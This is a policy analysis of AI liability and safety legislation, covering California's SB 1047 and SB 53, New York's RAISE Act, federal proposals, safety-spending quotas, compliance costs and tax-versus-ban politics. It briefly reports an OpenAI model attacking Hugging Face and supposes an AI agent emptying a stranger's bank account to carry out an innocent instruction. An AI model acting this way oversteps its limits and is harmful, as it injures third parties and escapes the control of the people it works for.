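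The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's liability for identical defective items at €70 million. The new one has no such cap, so in principle a catastrophe could cost a developer everything it owns. But only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use solely for work. If a model helped attackers destroy a power grid, injured residents could sue, but the electric utility could not use the directive to recover the cost of its equipment. Unless a country removes it, companies also keep a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense could excuse many failures of frontier models, because developers often do not know in advance what a model will do.

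### SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

In 2024 California came close to enacting SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic harm from AI. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to keep a model from causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

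The bill gave victims no new right to sue. The state attorney general could have sought damages and a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. Final training runs use about a tenth of research compute, so a 10 percent fine on every model would have raised the total cost of research compute by about 1 percent and caused a delay of about a day. The duty of care could have mattered more, because the attorney general could also have asked a court to block a dangerous release.

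Early versions of the bill let the state fine a developer for careless safety practices before anything went wrong. Anthropic wanted the state to rely on liability after a disaster instead, and in August 2024 legislators limited the fines to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. They also dropped a planned state agency and the perjury penalties for false safety statements. The amended bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

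After these changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, still opposed it. Both houses passed it by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Neither objection is about liability, so the veto is weak evidence that he would have rejected a liability bill with a different scope.

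Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At its October rate, Anthropic brings in that much revenue within seven minutes. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's duty of care, audits and shutdown requirement. A developer that follows SB 53's rules owes nothing under it if its model causes a catastrophe, though victims can still sue under older law.

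New York weakened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The legislature's version from June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

These laws could still make lawsuits easier to win, because a published safety plan that the developer ignored gives victims better evidence of negligence.

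California passed one law about lawsuits by victims, AB 316. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the law doesn't create strict liability and leaves other defenses in place.

Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025, would have gone much further. It would have made a developer strictly liable when a model injured someone who was not using it, if a person who did the same thing would have been negligent or committed an intentional wrong. If a user gave an AI agent an innocent instruction and the agent emptied a stranger's bank account to carry it out, the developer would owe the stranger the money. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's model bill, S 358 had no minimum death toll or dollar loss, so it would have covered the small incidents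 that can warn of larger ones. A committee held the bill for further study, which in Rhode Island usually means a bill will not pass.

### Proposals in Congress

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill, *S. 2937* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would let victims sue an AI developer in federal court for careless design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product or a dangerous defect. The developer would be strictly liable for a defect.

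To prove a defective design, victims normally have to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. If a developer uses the safest known design and the model still shuts down a hospital, there may be no such alternative. The victims would then have to persuade the court that the whole design was manifestly unreasonable, or that the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity would make developers pay for much of this remaining risk, but the bill does not.

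The bill would make a company that uses an AI system pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. This would help people harmed by a bankrupt startup's system and give customers a reason to avoid financially weak developers. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, or stop offering their systems there.

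Durbin and Hawley presented the bill as protection for children and other users of chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists the trial lawyers' association and several parents' groups among the bill's supporters. Critics thought it would stifle innovation or that its standards were too vague, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The firm also questioned the bill's coverage of harm that happened before Congress passed it.

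Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar rules in a draft bill of nearly 300 pages in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that developers would have to pay for financial losses, damaged reputations and psychological suffering as well as injuries. The draft would also repeal Section 230 and require developers of advanced AI to take part in federal safety tests or be fined at least $1 million a day. A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $365 million, which is less than two days' sales for a developer of Anthropic's size.

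The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, would not give victims a comparable right to sue. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), borrowed from the state laws instead. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers that broke these rules would face fines and court orders. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, a group of House Democrats working on AI policy rejected the draft the same day, and some Republicans feared that it would hold back innovation.

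In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care that would require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A blocked release could delay a model by months, far longer than any of the fines would. By the end of the month, the negotiations had stalled, and the Republican negotiator Ted Cruz said that a committee could take up the bill only after the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

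Other lawmakers turned to liability after an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley promoted a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill, which he sponsored with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply when an AI agent does the hacking.

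Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, because it usually requires showing that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it. If Hawley's bill only added to existing law, it would give victims little that negligence law doesn't already provide. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, thought existing law could handle many cases but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human defendants in mind.

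On October 7, Trahan released a separate draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue a developer whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A company that an agent breaks into is a third party because it never chose to use the model and had no contract with the developer. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

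None of these proposals appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. The table gives the last stage that each one publicly reached:

| Proposal | What developers would pay or answer for | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design, missing warnings, defects | Introduced and sent to committee |
| Blackburn's draft | Similar grounds, plus refusing federal tests | Discussion draft |
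| Great American AI Act | Breaking disclosure and audit rules | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Failing to take reasonable steps against catastrophes | Talks stalled, no text published |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Reckless design, hacking by agents | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act | Harm that agents do to third parties | Discussion draft |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

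### Bills to protect developers

Some lawmakers want to reduce developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work. A developer that published certain information about its model, including the model's known limits, would be immune from lawsuits over mistakes that occurred when a professional used it. A patient could still sue a doctor who had relied on a wrong AI diagnosis. NBC News reports that the bill would not protect developers that acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. Lummis's office argued that outdated liability rules expose developers to unlimited legal risk even when trained people use their tools. The bill doesn't appear to have advanced.

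The RISE Act would mostly move the cost of ordinary mistakes from developers to professionals and their insurers. It would help developers sell to hospitals and law firms but would do little about liability for a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

Illinois SB 3444, from 2026, would have shielded the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage. The shield would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Future of Life Institute's bill, by contrast, would impose strict liability at similar thresholds.

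OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and argued that it would reduce serious risks without keeping the technology from people. Anthropic opposed it. The legislature instead passed a law that requires outside audits of frontier developers.

The liability shield would have sped developers up very little, because even full strict liability delays them by only hours if the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The shield may matter more to investors, who might otherwise demand a higher return for the risk of losing everything.

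Another kind of protection, a safe harbor, rewards a developer for meeting a standard in advance. California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify developers and given certified developers a defense against lawsuits over injuries from their models. The effect on speed depends on how demanding the certification is. An easy test would give developers most of the benefit of a liability cap without requiring them to buy insurance, while preparing for a hard one could delay them more than the lawsuits would have. The bill stalled in the state Senate. Virginia passed a law on the same idea, but according to DLA Piper, it only requires officials to study whether private verification would work.

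### Federal override of state law

Congress can also remove liability by overriding state law (preemption). In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

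In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing AI developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. This would protect developers from state penalties in many of the catastrophes people worry about most, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped design.

The Great American AI Act has a narrower override. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models before deployment. General laws would still apply, so victims could sue for negligence. But the act would probably block a state law that made developers strictly liable for training a frontier model, because training comes before deployment. It might also block SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act would let states protect victims more strongly than federal law does.

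The Senate negotiators' bill would also override state AI laws, Stan reports. Supporters of an override point out that companies build models in one state and sell them in all fifty. Developers might accept a federal duty of care in return for relief from state laws. Whether that deal slowed them would depend on how strictly the government enforced the duty. If Congress removed state liability without replacing it, developers would be protected from liability they could otherwise face.

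### Why disclosure rules passed and broad liability did not

Industry opposition could explain why SB 1047 failed, but it does not explain the failure of SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. Proposals for broad liability and broad immunity may both have failed because each threatened a large group that was content with existing law. Disclosure rules draw less opposition because they leave courts to decide who pays. Anthropic, for instance, supported the disclosure bill SB 53.

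Cost is also part of the explanation. New York cut its maximum fines by 90 percent before the governor signed the bill, and California's maximum fine is very small relative to developers' sales. The Product Liability Directive is a counterexample, since the EU adopted strict liability without a cap, but it did so by updating a law that had covered other manufacturers for almost forty years. A legislator could defend that as treating software like other products, whereas a law aimed at a handful of frontier developers is open to the complaint that it punishes success.

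Lawmakers also seem more willing to act when there are victims they can meet. The people who might die in an AI catastrophe can't be identified in advance, so they can't come to a hearing. In April 2026 a Senate committee voted unanimously for criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots have sexual conversations with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026). Parents of children who had died or hurt themselves watched the vote. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, shows only one AI bill that had become law, which protects people from sexual images published without their consent.

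The Hugging Face attack is a partial test of this idea. Within three months it helped to produce two proposals on agents, a bipartisan bill from Hawley and Murphy and the Democratic CLAIM Act. Both are better suited to the victims of that attack than to a catastrophe, as the explanation predicts. It is too early to tell whether a real incident is enough to get such a bill through Congress.

Fear of falling behind China does less to explain the difference. Two Republicans at Hawley's hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed competition with China, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as skeptical of any strict requirements. But states passed disclosure and audit requirements even though the same fear applies to them. That fear better explains why Congress has done less than the states.

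The Trump administration also argues that new liability is unnecessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Courts have given this view some support. An American court let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, rejecting the defense that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*).

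Those cases concern chatbots and search results. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for AI agents and that few precedents establish how careful a developer must be. Weil agrees in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

The failures so far are only modest evidence that broad liability bills cannot pass. Congress enacts just a few percent of all bills introduced, and several of these proposals are only months old. SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature before the governor vetoed it. A governor with different views could have signed it, although by then its liability provisions would have added very little to a developer's costs.

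## Required safety spending and who can afford it

None of the liability bills would have specified how much developers must spend on safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. At the time, only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The money would pay for work such as finding out how models reach their answers, testing them for dangerous abilities and defending against attacks that use AI.

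OpenAI had made a smaller promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. The pledge left out any compute acquired later, so if OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the pledged amount would be under 1 percent of the total after three years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share.

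The frontier AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU set no minimum for safety spending.

### What developers would give up

Developers divide their compute among research that makes models more capable, safety research and service to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts from shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. If a law required a third of all research compute to go to safety, a developer could comply in two ways:

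| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Taking compute from capability research | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% |
| Taking compute from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Moving compute to safety leaves 27 percent less for capability research. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, that delays the developer by about five weeks. If the same share of researchers also moves to safety, the delay in Tadepalli's model grows by 1.8 months for each year the law is in force. After three years the total delay is six and a half months, somewhat less than the eight months from a 100 percent compute tax.

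A safety quota alone doesn't guarantee any slowdown, because the developer can take the required compute from customers and still release its next model on schedule. It would then serve customers with 44 percent less compute and lose revenue, which may slow it later.

Required safety spending may still reduce the danger. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and finds that extra safety research, paid for by customers and done mostly early, lowers it to 51 percent. These figures depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works. Gan also finds that customers lose less service if the compute for safety comes from slowing capability research instead, provided that capability research uses more than 64 percent of all compute. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than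 serving paying customers.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, would prevent developers from taking the compute for safety research from customers. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that developers use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, the pace of research varies with the square root of the compute it uses, so cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of a developer's compute would slow it to 32 percent of full speed. Most of that slowdown comes from the customer minimum. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would encourage a similar shift of compute toward customers or safety, but only once automated AI research had passed a threshold of severe risk.

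### Relabeling and useful safety research

A developer can meet a quota without changing much. It could count customer support filters, ordinary security or reliability testing as safety research. It could also move projects from its research budget to its product budget, which would lower the safety spending it owes. If half of the newly required safety work were capability research relabeled as safety, the initial delay would fall from five weeks to 16 days.

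Even honest developers would have trouble separating safety research from capability research. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. The method made models more likely to follow instructions, which also helped turn them into popular commercial chatbots. A developer under a quota would have good reason to choose safety projects that also improve its products. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research taking 25 percent of compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of capability research. In Gan's model, this assumption raises the pace from 32 to 45 percent of full speed.

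The AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish the results and code from their required safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for work that also benefited its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published everything, which is easier than judging whether a project was really about safety. But researchers might avoid testing their latest models to avoid revealing how they work, so the proposal lets auditors approve exceptions. It also starts the minimum at 5 percent, which is low enough to do little harm if companies waste it or use it for capabilities.

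Developers may also run out of good safety projects to fund. Bengio and colleagues argue that many safety problems need new ideas and that larger training runs alone won't solve them. A quota could require more spending than the available capable researchers could use. Some of the excess could go to monitoring AI agents as they work, which needs a lot of compute but fewer new ideas.

### What the current laws cost

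The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In California, a large developer must review its framework every year and update it within 30 days of any material change. It must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

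California's law mostly lets companies choose their own safety practices, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, so much of the compliance work is describing what they already do. They also don't have to repeat all of it for each of the three state laws, which *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes as an apparently coordinated set. All three let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

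Published cost estimates are rough. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act as it stood before New York amended it. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. Even at $500 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $1.4 million.

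Under the Biden administration, the federal government proposed a reporting rule for advanced AI and estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart divides this among 15 companies and gets about 333 hours each. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company.

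The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It counted only work beyond what developers already did, and assumed that each model would require five extra employees for at least three months, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, compliance would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of the investment in the model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to keep the estimate low, but it used San Francisco salaries, which are high.

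The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives a revenue figure to compare these costs with. The table uses the highest estimate for each rule:

| Rule | Estimated cost | Time OpenAI needed to take in that much | Share of revenue for a $500 million company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule, per year | $0.8 million | 11 minutes | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act, first year | $1.4 million | 19 minutes | 0.3% |
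| Draft EU rules, per model | about $1.6 million | 21 minutes | 0.3% |

These costs are too small to matter much, even for an unprofitable company like OpenAI. Suppose all the rules together, including the Illinois audit, cost a developer $10 million a year. If the developer spent as much on compute as Anthropic does, a surcharge of that size on its compute would delay it by about 40 minutes. By contrast, a rule requiring Anthropic to spend a third of its research compute on safety would take up about $7 billion worth of compute a year, if Anthropic divided its compute as Gan assumes.

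The main risk of delay comes from developers having to wait for someone else, such as an auditor. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody has the infrastructure to carry out the Illinois audits credibly. If a law required an audit before each release, a shortage of auditors could hold up a model for weeks.

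### Fixed and proportional costs

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it protects the largest companies. Whether it does depends on how the cost varies with a company's size. Suppose two developers each keep 10 percent of their revenue as profit:

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Profit | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Profit lost to a $10 million audit | 0.2% | 20% |
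| Profit lost to a 3 percent revenue tax | 30% | 30% |

The large company can recover the cost of the audit by raising its prices 0.02 percent, while the small one would have to raise its prices 2 percent and might lose customers to its competitor. The tax costs the large company far more money but gives it no such advantage.

Safety paperwork is mostly a fixed cost. In The Future Society's figures, compliance costs less than twice as much for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations as for one trained with 10²⁴, although the investment is 33 times as large. Taxes are easier on small companies, and Faivre and Cen add that even small firms can often meet a new tax obligation without hiring a compliance team. A safety quota is proportional to research, so it weighs most on new companies that do a lot of research and have few sales.

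Compulsory insurance could protect large companies from smaller competitors much more than paperwork does. The $200 million premium for $2 billion of cover would equal 0.4 percent of the large company's revenue and 40 percent of the small company's.

### What happened under the GDPR

*The high price of regulating AI*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, warns that AI rules could repeat the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of nearly every size.

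The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though not in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

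A study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 found larger effects. The law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* also cites the study's estimate that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps. The study relied largely on comparisons over time, so other changes in the app market could explain some of the decline.

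Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries by how much the EU's General Data Protection Regulation affected their markets. They estimated in 2022 that the law had reduced the average affected company's profits by 8 percent and its sales by 2 percent. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice the average, while large technology companies were barely affected.

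These studies make the entrenchment argument credible for rules that cover everyone. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI laws, which exempt small developers. But exemptions don't solve a problem seen in the website study, where websites dropped small suppliers partly to protect themselves. A hospital or bank might similarly prefer a large AI developer with an audited safety framework to a small developer that isn't required to have one.

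### Developers who give their models away

Liability and insurance may be hardest on developers of open-weight models. A company that sells access to its model can watch for misuse, block a dangerous customer or withdraw the model. If it releases the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run. An insurer would therefore cover a risk that nobody can reduce after the release. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer's liability would last five years.

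The open developer also can't charge users for the risk. Suppose two equally popular models are each expected to cause $20 million in damage a year. A closed developer with $2 billion in sales can cover this by raising its prices 1 percent. An open developer earns nothing when others run its model, so it has to pay the $20 million with money from another business. A company like Meta could use its advertising revenue, but a startup or a nonprofit might have to stop releasing models. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns that lawsuits over uses developers can't oversee would force many projects to close or leave the state. A token tax, by contrast, would favor open models.

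Part of this burden is justified, because a model that nobody can withdraw is riskier. The case for relief is that open developers can't charge for the benefits they create either, such as free models for researchers to study and lower prices for customers from added competition. Policymakers have mostly responded with exemptions. The EU's code of practice, for example, exempts open-source models from its transparency duties unless they pose a systemic risk, according to interface, a European think tank. But exempting the most capable models would remove the cost where mistakes are hardest to undo.

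### Thresholds and the price of entry

California and New York reserve their heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York also exempts universities' academic research. The revenue threshold spares startups most of the cost until they can afford it, but a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train a frontier model and still count as small.

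A compute threshold would cover that laboratory. It also works as a rough test of wealth, since 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million in 2023, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations at tens of millions of euros. But computing gets cheaper, and if a dollar buys 1.4 times as much of it each year, a run that cost $100 million in 2023 costs $36 million three years later. A law can add a dollar threshold to the compute threshold, as SB 1047 did. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that a broad definition still burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

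Under a rule as expensive as the one-third quota, a developer's costs would jump sharply when it crossed a single threshold. A progressive rate would avoid this. If the quota applied only to research spending above $500 million, a developer with a $1 billion research budget would have to spend $167 million on safety, or 17 percent of that budget. One with a $20 billion budget would have to spend $6.5 billion, or 32.5 percent.

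The strongest reply to the entrenchment argument is that almost nobody can afford to build frontier AI already. The Future Society estimated that the chips, other hardware, staff and energy for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would cost almost €2 billion. Compliance work costing €1.4 million won't deter anyone who can raise that much. The reply doesn't hold for large insurance premiums, which could stop a company that has raised enough to train a model but has little revenue.

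*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests another way to protect small companies. AI could soon do much of the testing, record keeping and reporting, so a law could take effect only when the software makes compliance cheap enough. Automation would also remove most of the slowdown that compliance work causes, though it would not shorten required waiting periods.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The endorsement is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors, because the law costs its main competitors about as little as it costs OpenAI.

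### Would fewer developers mean slower AI?

If higher costs drove some developers out, the others would feel less pressure to hurry. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026 after it released competitive new models and cut prices aggressively. A monopolist would have had less reason to do either, and would also gain less from a better model because many of its sales would replace sales of the old one.

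However, the surviving developers would earn more and could use the chips that the others gave up. Suppose five developers have ten units of compute each, two quit, and the other three take over their chips. Each survivor then has 67 percent more compute, which at 24-fold yearly growth puts it about two months ahead of schedule. In that case, having fewer competitors would slow the frontier only if it led the survivors to wait more than two months longer than they otherwise would have.

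Evidence from other industries doesn't settle which effect is larger. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2005 that British companies patented more as competition increased, up to a point, and less beyond it. In their theory, competition encourages innovation most among companies with similar technology, because each can escape its rivals by getting ahead. The leading AI developers have similar technology, so losing one might well slow the others. Losing a small follower would probably change little, since it would free up few chips and the leaders aren't racing against it.

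## Whether taxes and liability are easier to pass than bans

Progressives in Congress proposed both a ban and a tax in 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data center construction until Congress regulates AI. In August, Greg Casar introduced his token tax with two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Neither bill appears to have reached a vote by early December.

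States and counties have done more. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) counted more than 50 counties that had banned data centers, nearly all temporarily. It also found bills for statewide bans in at least 18 legislatures, though many of the bills had stalled in committee.

| Measure | Kind | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium | Ban | Proposed |
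| Casar's token tax | Tax | Introduced |
| Salinas's federal electricity tax | Tax | Introduced |
| Maine's 18-month moratorium | Ban | Passed both chambers, vetoed |
| County moratoria | Ban | More than 50 adopted by May 2026 |
| Virginia's electricity tax | Tax | In force since July 2026 |

Maine's moratorium would have been the first statewide ban on very large data centers. Governor Janet Mills said she would have signed it if it had exempted one project on the site of a closed mill in Jay. A tax would have let that project go ahead at a higher cost.

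### Fifty-one votes or sixty

Opponents can block most bills in the US Senate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Tax bills can avoid this through budget reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority. Faivre and Cen consider this a significant advantage of taxing AI. A strict liability law or a ban on large training runs would normally need 60 votes.

Under the Senate's Byrne rule, a single senator can challenge any provision of a reconciliation bill that doesn't change federal revenue or spending, or changes it only incidentally. In 2025, Republicans tried to use reconciliation to free gun silencers from a $200 federal tax and the registration rules that go with it. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that dropping the registration rules broke the Byrne rule, so the final law only cut the tax to zero. A compute tax and the reporting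 needed to collect it could therefore probably pass through reconciliation, but a duty to test models for dangerous abilities probably could not.

Congress has occasionally used a tax as a ban. White phosphorus matches poisoned the workers who made them, so in 1912 Congress taxed the matches heavily enough to end their production. A similar tax on frontier training might not qualify for reconciliation under the Byrne rule, because a tax that nobody pays raises no revenue. A tax low enough that developers would pay it and keep training is more likely to qualify.

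The president also has to sign the bill, or two thirds of both chambers have to override a veto. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI because he worries about China. His term ends in January 2029, so the simple majority may not help much before then.

A tax that passes by simple majority is also easier to undo than a ban, which would usually take 60 Senate votes to repeal. In 2022, Democrats used reconciliation to charge oil and gas companies for leaking methane, starting at $900 a ton. Republicans used reconciliation in 2025 to postpone the charge until 2034.

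### What states can do alone

Some states make taxes harder to pass than bans. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber to raise taxes but only a simple majority for most other laws. A strict liability law there would therefore need fewer votes than a compute tax.

States can adopt strict liability without Congress, because most American injury law is state law. They can also tax data centers, and their cities and counties can refuse to let companies build them. But a local ban doesn't stop a company from training a model elsewhere, whereas a liability law can make the developer pay for harm to the state's residents wherever it trained the model. Congress could still override such a law. The overrides proposed so far target state rules on AI development, so they threaten strict liability more than an electricity tax that treats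 all data centers alike.

### What voters say they want

Pollsters have asked about AI taxes and AI bans many times, but they have apparently never asked whether people would rather tax frontier training or ban it. The closest comparison is in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). In June, the polling company asked 1,000 adults to check any of seven policies they wanted. About 40 percent chose taxing AI companies and data centers to pay every American a dividend, 36 percent chose removing data centers' tax breaks, and 18 percent chose banning the use of AI. This comparison favors the tax because the tax came with a payment to everyone, while the ban would have covered all AI use.

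Milder bans poll much better. In an Oregon poll, two thirds of voters supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers, and nearly 75 percent opposed tax breaks for them (VanderHart, 2026, *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*).

Support for a ban also depends on what else is on offer. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) covers a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that wants stricter AI rules. One question described a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe. The "guardrails" in the table are mandatory safety measures for AI companies:

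| Choice offered | For the ban | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| No new local data centers, or data centers without AI regulation | 57% | 21% |
| No new local data centers, or data centers with guardrails on AI | 38% | 47% |

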